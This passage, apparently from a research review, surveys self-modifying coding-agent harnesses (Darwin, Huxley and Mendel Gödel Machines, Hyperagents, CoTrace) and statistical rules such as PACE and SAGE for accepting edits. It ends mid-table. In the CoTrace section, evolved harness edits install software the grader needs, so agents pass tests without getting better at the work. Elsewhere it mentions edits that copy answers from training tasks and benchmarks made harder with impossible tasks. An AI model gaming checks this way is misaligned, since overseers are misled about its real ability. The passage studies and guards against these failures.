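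Google DeepMind reported several gains in Google's own systems. One search found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made a kernel for Google's own chips 23% faster and cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. That kernel must have taken only about 5% of the training time, by the formula for whole programs in the section on re-measuring speed-ups.

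These gains matter more than a benchmark score because Google used the changes in production and experts had already worked on the code. Even small percentage gains in such large systems are worth a lot of money. But like the savings from ECO, the figures come from Google, and they cover only the most successful edits. While they show that search can improve heavily optimized software, they don't show how often proposed edits succeed.

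Ji and Ding place AlphaEvolve in a line of systems from the earlier FunSearch to CodeEvolve, an open-source version. Outside researchers can run it on their own problems and log every attempt. Other searches change the agent's own code instead of a separate program.

### What the method requires

Karpathy has claimed that agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. That condition excludes a lot of software work. If only 3% of trials succeed, a search needs dozens of them for each success, so each trial must be efficient, automatic and safe to undo. The time a trial takes also depends on which change the agent tries. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model to aim for the most improvement per unit of time instead of per trial. This method did better than ordinary training within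 the same time limit.

The measured difference must also be larger than the noise. In Prime Intellect's contest, an official record required eight training runs of the same code, because a single run could look better by chance. If each improvement is 0.3%, most of the budget may go to confirming changes rather than finding them.

If a full trial is too expensive, the search has to use a smaller stand-in, as autoresearch did, and somebody must check that the gains carry over. METR (2026) doubts that much can be learned about models with 100 billion or more parameters from the nanoGPT contest, whose model has 124 million. Some gains do carry over. The Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's parameters, was developed by a person in the contest and is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. The contest's public record lists only the attempts that worked, and it doesn't show how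 often their gains carry over to large models.

For complex software, the hardest requirement to meet is a score that covers everything people care about. A faster template engine must still produce the right pages, use a reasonable amount of memory and remain readable to its maintainers. The loop will keep a change that raises the score even if it harms something the score leaves out. Karpathy's agent had one number to improve and 630 lines of code to work with. Kahn points out that the code that trains the largest models is orders of magnitude bigger.

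Some work has no obvious score. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to create a difficult and meaningful benchmark for other agents, and the loop kept the hardest version that passed a review by language models. The review was needed because an agent can always make a benchmark harder by making its tasks impossible. Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. When people specified in detail what to measure and which sources to use, Opus scored 66 and 84 on the two resulting benchmarks.

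## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit programs can also edit its own harness. Researchers study self-modification largely because an edit that makes the agent a better programmer might help it write the next edit. But mistakes can compound too, because an agent that breaks its own editing tool can no longer repair itself.

### From proof to testing

The idea is older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors, described programs that produce and evaluate modified versions of themselves. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the change raises its expected utility, which is its average score over all possible outcomes.

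In the formula from the first section, *b*, the share of unhelpful changes that get through, is then zero if the assumptions behind the proofs are true. But *a*, the share of good changes that get through, is also close to zero, because nobody can prove that a typical change to a real agent will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Whether it helps depends on the language model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

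Current systems therefore test each change instead of proving that it helps. They run the changed agent on a set of programming tasks and count how many it solves. This lets them accept useful changes, but they also accept some that are useless or harmful.

Most of these systems edit only the harness and leave the language model unchanged, so any gain comes from using the same model better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

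The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only one. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent with a higher score is more likely to be picked, and one that already has many working offspring is less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one feature that might have prevented a failure.
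3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

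The first agent had only a command line and an editor that could show or replace whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages, and most exercises need a solution in a single file. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve them.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
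|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Some of the new features are ones a human programmer might have added at the start, such as an editor that can show selected lines and replace a piece of text instead of a whole file. Other features made the agent try a task several times, take its earlier attempts into account, and use a language model to choose the best result.

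Only 51.3% of the offspring on SWE-bench (consistent with 41 of 80) could still edit code. The share that improved on their parents was lower still, because some of the working offspring scored worse. Two of these, from rounds 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best agent, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Part of each drop may have been chance, though, since the score of an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

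Keeping an archive means a bad change does much less harm. A poor agent uses up its trial and perhaps a few later rounds, but its better ancestors remain available. In the table's last row, by contrast, each edit built on the latest working agent, good or bad, and 80 rounds produced almost no improvement.

The row for always editing the best agent shows the result for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that imitates SICA, a self-improving coding agent that Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison introduced in 2025. In SICA, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent both solves programming tasks and edits its own code, but SICA builds on its best version. The imitation copies only this way of choosing a parent, so its 39.7% result does not measure the performance of SICA itself.

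The 38.0% on Polyglot is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the same 50 tasks that the search used to pick the best agent. On all 225 tasks, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. That implies a rise from about 14% to 29% on the 175 tasks outside the search, so most of the gain is real. The gain also seems repeatable, since three runs averaged 40.7% on the search's tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

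### What its successors changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores. But a search needs parents whose descendants will do well, and the two low-scoring ancestors of its best agent show that these can be different agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, therefore judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have solved (*s*) and failed (*f*), and draws a random number from the distribution

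Beta(κ(1 + *s*), κ(1 + *f*)).

The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. Each agent's draws centre on (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*), roughly its family's success rate, and vary less as results accumulate. A larger κ also reduces this variation, which favours families that have already done well over those with few results.

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 100, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 70 of 100. A scores higher on its own, but combining each agent's results with its descendants' gives A a success rate of 27% and B a rate of 65%. The system's random draws centre on these combined rates, so it will almost always edit B.

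The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates tests more carefully than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests every working offspring on at least 60 tasks. After each task, the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides whether to run another test or create another agent. It creates an agent when *N*^α is at least the number of agents, where *N* is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the archive grows past 20 agents only after 400 tests.

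Neither system changed how an agent diagnoses a failure. Each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task, which may have failed for reasons specific to that task. The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way the Huxley version does, but adds two kinds of comparison. The editor can compare the same agent's attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare the agent's attempt with a different agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the editor looks for what it did differently and adapts the idea to the failing agent's code.

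Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model. A harness has *L* parts, *d* of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if all of the *k* parts it needs are sound. The chance of success is

((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*.

If an agent has 100 parts, 20 of them faulty, and each task needs five parts, the agent solves about 33% of tasks. Repairing half of the faulty parts raises this to 59%. A single failure shows only that at least one of the five parts used is faulty. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two parts with the first, the editor needs to examine only those two.

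In this model, comparisons provably raise the chance of a correct repair. But the proof assumes that the comparison is sound, for example that the two failures have a common cause. If they don't, the editor may look for the fault in the wrong place. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

The Mendel Gödel Machine evolved a harness that raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. This gain is far larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although the two used different models and starting points. With the Mendel harness, the small model also scored higher than GPT-5 did on the leaderboard. This shows how much a harness can matter, but not that the small model is better, because GPT-5 didn't have the same harness.

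In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that reads the logs and decides what to change, and the agents can't alter it. This works for coding because a better programmer should also be better at editing its own code, but an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers has no such advantage. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program, which can edit both.

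In the first version of this program, the task-solving part makes a single call to a language model. The editing part receives the locations of the code and past results, along with the number of rounds remaining, and may change anything in the code. On Polyglot, the program gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, without a procedure designed for coding. It also improved at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where the Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly unless people adapted it. The methods for selecting parents and testing stayed fixed in the main experiments.

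*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also lets a model rewrite the procedure that edits its harness, but keeps the code that controls those rewrites fixed. The tests use text-based games and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview. The evolved harnesses raised progress by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult games, but not on NetHack, which was too hard for the model. A harness can't supply an ability that the model lacks, and if every attempt fails in the same way, the scores don't show which edits help. The gains may be larger than they would be in normal use, because Zhou switched off the model's reasoning while it played, and a harness could recover some of the lost performance by telling the model to plan.

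### What gets proposed and what survives

*CoTrace* (2026) provides the most detailed record of harness edits, with 216 proposed sets of changes. A separate, stronger model proposed them for agents running on small Qwen models, so this is not strictly self-modification. Most of the experiments also trained the small model between rounds of editing, but they tested each new harness with the model's parameters fixed.

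In a typical round, the stronger model reads failed attempts at terminal tasks, such as setting up a server or repairing a script from the command line. It proposes five changes to the harness, then five more that build on the best of those. The version that scores best on 50 search tasks is then tested on 102 other tasks, and those results determine whether it replaces the current harness.

| Type of change | Share of the 216 proposals |
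|---|---|
| Adds a processor (code that runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop) | 61% |
| Rewrites the instructions to the model | 20% |
| Removes a processor | 13% |
| Changes nothing | 25% |
| Adds a tool | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one proposal can contain several types of change. The proposals that change nothing aren't necessarily mistakes, since the model's brief was to prefer making no change over adding a special case that helps with only one task.

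Ten harnesses were good enough to replace the one before, about one for every 20 proposals. Together they contained 19 added processors, and these were a narrower selection than the ones proposed:

| Purpose of the added processor | Among proposals | Among accepted harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent repeating the same commands | 37% | 53% |
| Watches the step limit or makes the agent check its work | 13% | 26% |
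| Installs software that the grading program needs | 16% | 21% |
| Other | 30% | none |

Most of these processors handle ordinary lapses, such as running the same failing command over and over, and would probably help on many kinds of task. The third type, however, helps the agent pass the test without making it better at the work itself. The two highest-scoring harnesses each used a processor of this third type and one that stops repetition, and kept the original five-line instructions.

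Winning on the search tasks was a weak sign of real improvement. Of 17 winners, nine improved the score on the other 102 tasks, about as many as would have done so by luck if none had any effect. The average effect was +0.18 tasks, while repeated measurements of the same agent usually differ by about two tasks. One harness scored 61 in one evaluation and 66 in another with the same model.

Some of the winners probably did help. One solved four more tasks than the previous harness, and again solved four more when the researchers combined it with the original, untrained model in a separate evaluation. Others made performance worse, including one that solved six fewer tasks. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when some changes are useful, but a system has to tell those apart from the harmful ones. When the researchers let one of the smaller agents go through five rounds without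 the second test, its success rate on the search tasks fell from 26.7% to zero.

### Do the gains transfer?

A harness might score higher only because it suits one model or one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing the Darwin Gödel Machine's harnesses with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Where the harness evolved | Where they tested it | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
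|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

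The paper concludes that the improvements are general, but its table supports this only for the harness developed on SWE-bench. That harness scored nearly as well on Polyglot as the one developed there (28.9% compared with 30.7%), and it tripled the score of a newer model. The harness developed on Polyglot gained only about three tasks out of 225 with either Claude model, and its gain on SWE-bench could be due to chance. It may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

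DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% on Polyglot using the Mendel Gödel Machine's harness, which was evolved with the small Qwen model. That score alone doesn't show how much the harness contributed, because a much stronger model may also do well in a simple harness.

*CoTrace* evolved its harnesses on terminal tasks and also tested them on 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The untrained Qwen model solved 34.7% of these in mini-swe-agent, a minimal human-designed harness, and 37.3% in an evolved one. The evolved harness nearly halved the number of tasks on which the agent submitted no patch, from 108 to 59. But the agent solved only eight more tasks, so most of the additional patches were wrong. One would expect this result if the edits mainly keep an agent from getting stuck.

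### Evolved and human-designed harnesses

Gains look larger when the starting harness is simpler. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from a very simple one, so part of the rise from 20% to 50% came from adding tools that human designers would have included anyway. *CoTrace* started from a harness that people had tuned over several rounds, and its researchers estimate that a bare one would have roughly doubled the apparent gains. From that stronger start, and without training the models, evolving the harness raised the larger Qwen model's score from 77 to 81 of 102 tasks and the smaller one's from 65 to 66.

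A comparison with finished human designs is more informative. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced. On Polyglot it did far better than Aider, an open-source coding agent whose developers had tested it on Polyglot for about a year. Both comparisons used the same tasks as the search, which favours the evolved agents. Companies' private agents still scored higher on SWE-bench.

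In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), Tang, Tao and colleagues compared an evolved harness with OpenHands by training a small Qwen model inside each and testing the results on three bug-fixing benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, edited the evolved harness. For instance, when the small model began to skip its tests late in training, GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool that prepares a patch so that it runs the related tests automatically.

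| Harness | Written guidance during training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | No | 35.3% |
| OpenHands | No | 39.0% |
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 38.3% |
| Evolved from mini-swe-agent | Yes | 44.9% |

The evolved harness beat OpenHands by 5.9 points, but the model trained in it had also received written guidance on how to repair code. A fairer estimate compares each harness with mini-swe-agent under the same guidance. OpenHands then adds 3.7 points and the evolved harness 6.6, a gap of 2.9. The real gap may be smaller, because the first model in the table trained on twice as many attempts as the other three, which understates OpenHands' gain. This is reasonable evidence that a strong model can adapt a harness to a weaker model at least as well as a general human design does, but it doesn't show that the weaker model could have adapted the harness itself.

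The Darwin Gödel Machine's best harness makes several attempts at each task and chooses the best, a method that raises most agents' scores. Part of its gain therefore comes from using more compute per task. A fair test would give the original harness the same amount of compute per task, but the table of the Darwin Gödel Machine's results doesn't include this comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution*, a 2026 evaluation cited by Zhou, found that evolved harnesses can overfit badly and may do no better than simple methods such as choosing the best of several attempts.

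### Do later agents become better at improving themselves?

An agent can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at changing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers one way to distinguish these abilities. In one version of the experiment, the starting agent made every edit, and the agents it produced only solved tasks. Only 32.5% of the agents produced this way could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when the evolved agents edited themselves. The best agent scored 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% with self-editing.

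The evolved agents seem to have been better editors, at least in that they broke themselves less often. A difference of 41 to 26 working offspring out of 80 would be fairly unlikely by chance if each edit were independent. But edits in the same run aren't independent, because a good early agent can improve many later ones. On Polyglot, the full system's three runs varied so little that luck is unlikely to explain the other version's 28%.

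*Hyperagents* tests the question more directly. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them create agents for a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The transferred agents were good at this, and nearly all the benefit came from their editing part rather than their task-solving part. During evolution, the editing part had gained a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions, both useful for improving almost any program.

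This is good evidence that a system can learn to make better changes. Improvement would accelerate only if each round of better editing made the next round easier by more than the remaining problems got harder. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish this. Their experiments covered fixed tasks with an unchanging language model, which limits how much any harness can achieve.

In *CoTrace*, harness edits soon stopped producing gains, even though training also improved the model. In its longest run, the second round's harness solved four more tasks than the previous one. The winning harnesses from the next three rounds solved four, six and four fewer tasks than the harness they were meant to replace. By then most of the easy tasks were no longer in the search set, and the proposals kept repeating the same few kinds of processor.

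## Rules for accepting a change, and the errors they let through

In the *CoTrace* experiments, many harness edits that scored highest on the search tasks brought no gain elsewhere. Some of those edits were probably useless to begin with, but the search also had a weak selection rule. Like most such systems, it picked the edit with the best score on a small set of tasks. In 2026, several groups treated this choice as a statistical problem and designed stricter rules.

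### Testing many changes on the same tasks

Suppose a search tests every change on the same 40 problems, and a useless change alters the outcome on ten of them. Each altered outcome is equally likely to be a win (the new version solves a problem that the old one didn't) or a loss (the reverse). The score rises if at least six of the ten are wins, which has a probability of

(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.38.

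So a rule of keeping any change that raises the score would accept this one 38% of the time. A harmful change with a 40% chance of a win on each altered outcome would still raise the score 17% of the time.

If the search measures both versions again for each comparison, every useless change has the same 38% chance of being accepted, so the search accepts about 19 out of 50. Comparing each change with the best score so far leads to fewer false acceptances, as in the earlier calculation for autoresearch. But lucky measurements of earlier accepted changes inflate the best score, so a real improvement may fail to beat it.

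A larger test set protects against harmful changes but doesn't stop useless ones from piling up. If the set is ten times as large and a useless change alters 100 outcomes, the change looks better 46% of the time, more often than on the smaller set because ties are rarer. A harmful change that alters as many outcomes, with a 40% chance of a win on each, looks better less than 2% of the time. The larger set also makes the false gains smaller.

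Reusing the tasks also means that a model that has seen the failures on them can propose changes that suit only those 40 tasks. Using new tasks for every decision would prevent this, but few projects have an endless supply of tasks with known answers. Another standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Five straight wins are enough for a single test at the 5% level, but if a search plans 100 tests and divides the 5% equally between them, each test needs 11. This calculation requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which isn't possible in an open-ended search.

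### PACE

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes an acceptance rule that remains valid however often the search looks at the results for a candidate. For each proposed change, it works as follows:

1. The old and new versions attempt the same problem.
2. If both succeed or both fail, the rule ignores the problem.
3. Otherwise it sets *w* to 1 if the new version won and 0 if the old one did, and updates a running total *E*, which starts at 1: *E* ← *E*(1 + λ(2*w* − 1)).
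4. It accepts the change as soon as *E* ≥ 1/α. If the problems run out first, it rejects the change.

*E* is like a gambler's money, and λ is like the fraction staked on the new version each time. ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5, so a win multiplies *E* by 1.5 and a loss halves it. With α = 0.05, the target is 20. The new version can reach it with eight straight wins, which bring *E* to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. After one loss, it needs ten wins, because nine bring *E* only to 19.2.

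If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. In a fair game like this, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in 20, since otherwise the average outcome would exceed the starting amount. This holds whenever the gambler stops, so the search can accept a change early without weakening the guarantee.

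The rule requires a lot of evidence. With 40 problems, each used once, a lead of eight wins is a gain of 20 percentage points. More problems would help detect some improvements, but not all. If a better version wins 55% of the problems on which the two versions differ, losses shrink *E* faster than wins increase it, and the chance of acceptance is at most 16% even with unlimited problems. A smaller λ would let more such changes through, but each decision would take longer.

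ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on school mathematics problems. Another model proposed edits to their instructions. The acceptance rules used 40 problems. ZayxShawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 others and counted the acceptance as false if the edit didn't raise accuracy there. In the first experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, so removing it was a large, real improvement. In the second, no such improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied randomly from run to run.

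| Experiment and model size | Keep if score rose: accepted per run | False | Change in accuracy (points) | PACE: accepted per run | False | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Harmful sentence, 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| Nothing to find, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
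| Nothing to find, 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| Nothing to find, 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0 |

In the first experiment, PACE accepted the one real improvement and nothing else. The simple rule also accepted that improvement, along with edits that in some runs undid much of the benefit. With the larger model, the simple rule's final gain had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs, compared with 4 for PACE. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early. In the second experiment, PACE's "33%" comes from about one accepted edit in three runs, so it is weak evidence of PACE's error rate.

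Most of the benefit seems to come from requiring statistical evidence at all. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in the first experiment and accepted fewer than one edit per run in the second. PACE's advantage is that nobody has to choose the number of problems in advance.

PACE can also miss part of a real gain. ZayxShawn made the planted sentence milder, so that removing it gained only about 18 points. PACE then gained 14 points on average and the simple rule gained all 18, though 17% of the simple rule's acceptances were harmful. PACE's shortfall fits the calculation above, in which an edit needs a lead of about 20 points on 40 problems.

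The experiments used small, old models, edited instructions instead of code, and ran each setting three to five times. The guarantee also covers a single decision, not a whole run. With 100 useless changes, PACE may still accept up to five on average. This is the same 5% rate as in the first section's example, where two thirds of the accepted changes didn't help. Limiting the risk of any false acceptance in those 100 decisions to 5% would require an α of 0.0005, and a change would need 19 straight wins instead of eight. No setting of α protects against an edit that works on the 40 problems but fails elsewhere.

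### Measuring the noise with a null control

Researchers can also directly measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. They can use a null control, which is a change that should have no effect, and test it the same way as the other changes. Sehgal and colleagues did something similar when they timed the same base code twice.

In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) used null controls to improve a support system for the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. The system reads users' conversations with a chatbot and decides what caused each failure, such as missing documentation or a broken tool. People, not a model, proposed changes to its rules and prompts. The researchers compared the resulting diagnoses with those of human experts on 150 chatbot answers.

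Rewording a prompt without altering its meaning changed 9 of the system's 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. The new text made the system query its models again instead of reusing stored answers. Only two diagnoses changed both times, so the researchers couldn't simply remove a few unstable cases.

Three of the 12 real changes tried were accepted. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 117 cases with the first accepted change, then to 120 and 123 with the other two. The first change affected only when one component could overrule another. It used stored answers and corrected nine diagnoses without spoiling any. The other two gained three cases each, which the total alone can't distinguish from noise, because the number of correct diagnoses can easily rise or fall by three if ten change at random.

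Before testing each change, the researchers therefore named the cases it should correct and the cases it should leave alone, and they accepted the change only if both predictions held. A change is much less likely to correct those particular cases by luck than to improve the total by luck. On 52 cases kept out of the design work, agreement rose from 35 to 40, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

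A null control also corrects for regression to the mean. Suppose a chatbot answers each of 100 questions badly half the time. Someone collects the roughly 50 bad answers from one run, changes the prompt, and asks those questions again. About 25 of the new answers will be good even if the new prompt does nothing. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues tested repairs to the chatbot itself by comparing the repaired version with a fresh run of the unrepaired one, not with the run in which they had found the failures. In these tests, about a quarter of individual answers changed without any repair.

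The same problem affects any agent that edits itself after failing a task and then retries the task. If the agent's success varies from run to run, some retries will succeed even though the edit fixed nothing.

### Repairs that damage something else

A change can fix the failure that prompted it and still make the software worse. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents write new rules for themselves. The rules are plain-language instructions, not code. After a failure, the agent proposes a rule, and a separate program that the agent can't edit decides whether to keep it.

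Where possible, the program replays up to three recorded sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two successful ones. It scores each session between 0 and 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and called the right tools. It keeps the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

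The researchers ran this system with four models on three benchmarks of office, command-line and customer-service tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and replay decided 803 of them:

| Decision after replay | Rules |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 420 |
| Rejected: improved the target but damaged something else | 211 |
| Rejected: didn't improve the target | 172 |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved their target but damaged something else. They made up 26% of all the rules that replay decided, and a third of the 631 that improved their target. A system that checked only whether the original failure had gone away would have kept all 211.

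The true rate of damage could be higher or lower. Two sessions that had gone well cover very little of what an agent does, so the replays must have missed many side effects. But some of the apparent damage will also have been due to chance, because agents behave differently from run to run and the program checks many scores. If a harmless rule had a 2% chance of lowering each of 20 scores by 0.05, the program would reject it a third of the time. Nobody repeated the replays to see how often the decisions would change.

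Replay wasn't possible on the command-line tasks because it required rebuilding the whole environment for each rule. Instead, the program checked the next three sessions and kept the rule if the failure became less frequent. It had no earlier records, so it used 100% as the previous failure rate. If the failure occurs in half of all sessions, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the next three will be free of it, so even a useless rule would usually pass. The program rejected no rules in the four runs on these tasks.

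Agents with the whole system scored higher than those without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test a version that keeps every proposed rule, so these comparisons don't show how much the acceptance test contributed. The system also made runs 1.7 to 7 times slower.

### Counting regressions separately

An average score can hide a regression. If an edit lets an agent solve 11 more tasks but breaks 10 it used to solve, the average still rises. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed an acceptance rule that counts newly solved and newly broken tasks separately. The rule applies to edits of an agent's "skill document", which holds instructions for its workflow and tools.

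Let *w* be the number of tasks that only the new version solves, *ℓ* the number that only the old version solves, and *s* the number that the old version solves in total. A setting *c*, at least 1, fixes how many new successes it takes to make up for one regression. SAGE accepts an edit if it meets three conditions:

- *w* − *cℓ* is above zero.
- The result is unlikely to be luck. If each of the *w* + *ℓ* altered outcomes had a probability of *c*/(1 + *c*) of being a win, the chance of at least *w* wins would be below α.
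- The share of old successes that it breaks, *ℓ*/*s*, stays below a fixed limit or equals it.

With *c* = 1, the second condition is a coin-flip test. A result at least as good as five wins and three losses would occur by luck 36% of the time, so an edit with that record fails at the 5% level. An edit with eight wins and no losses passes, because that would occur by luck 0.4% of the time. With *c* = 2, the same eight wins and no losses barely pass, at 3.9%.

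The researchers compared SAGE with the usual rule, which keeps any edit that raises the score. The same system proposed edits under both rules. They tested four models on five benchmarks, including mathematics, spreadsheets and household tasks in a text world. Under the usual rule, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already solve. Under SAGE, they broke at most 5.1%, and the share was lower than under the usual rule in 19 of the 20 settings.

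SAGE also ended with the higher score in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points and the statistical test for the other 2.5. SAGE never accepts an edit that the usual rule would reject in the same situation, so the gain must come from avoiding bad edits. An edit that breaks many tasks also gives every later edit a worse starting point.

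Individual differences are less certain. On four benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4's final scores under both rules are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests that each test had 82 questions. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 5.5 points, which leaves some doubt about a gain of 2 or 3 points. The consistency across settings is still good evidence of an overall benefit. SAGE's statistical guarantee, like PACE's, covers only one comparison, but the search reuses its test tasks.

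*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check. It accepts a change to a harness only if the change improves accuracy on the current batch of tasks without lowering it on recent batches. Suppose there are two recent batches and a change alters ten outcomes in each of the three. A useless change then passes about 15% of the time, compared with 38% if only the current batch is tested. A good change, whose altered outcomes each have a 60% chance of being improvements, passes 44% of the time instead of 63%. The check removes more useless changes than good ones but still lets many useless ones through. Before this check, another part of the system rejects edits that copy answers from the training tasks or fill the instructions with examples.

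### When individually approved changes accumulate

Changes that each pass a test can together make an agent worse. Tayebati and colleagues recorded this in detail for five of their 16 comparisons. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 168 office tasks while its set of approved rules grew from an average of 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.017 above that of the same model without rules to 0.016 below it.

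The decline has a p-value of 0.02, but with five comparisons there is about a one in ten chance that at least one would show a trend this strong by luck. Accumulated rules can do harm, but they don't always. GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage on the same tasks as its rules grew from 10 to 47, and the trend was positive in three of the five comparisons.

The researchers suggest two possible causes. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model. By the last quarter, the model was reading 2.5 times as much text per step as the version without rules.

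Testing each rule individually could hardly have prevented this. If the 57 additional rules contributed equally to the decline, each lowered the score by about 0.0006, while the replay test's threshold is a drop of 0.05. The system also retested its whole set of rules on recorded failures, but it applied the same threshold to each case, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks.

Code has the same problem when each change does less harm than the test can detect, like the false acceptances in the first section, which each slowed a program by half a percent. Occasionally running a large test of the current version against the original would reveal the total harm. Removing accepted changes one at a time, as the strongest models did in Prime Intellect's contest, can then help find the ones responsible.

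### A lower bound on the total gain

How much must a change improve the failed tasks to make up for possible damage elsewhere? Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that the agent's average score over all tasks rises by at least

*L* − (1 − *Z*)δ.

Here *Z* is the share of attempts that currently fail. *L* is the amount that improvement on the failed tasks adds to the overall average, so it already reflects how common those tasks are. δ is an upper limit on the average absolute change in expected score across the tasks that currently succeed.

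Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks and a new version solves a quarter of the tasks it failed, so *L* is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If success rates on the other tasks change by at most 4 percentage points on average, the possible loss is 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032, so the agent's overall success rate rises by at least 1.8 percentage points.

The same repair is worth less to a better agent:

| Tasks that currently fail (*Z*) | Gain if a quarter of them succeed (*L*) | Possible loss with δ = 0.04 | Guaranteed change |
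|---|---|---|---|
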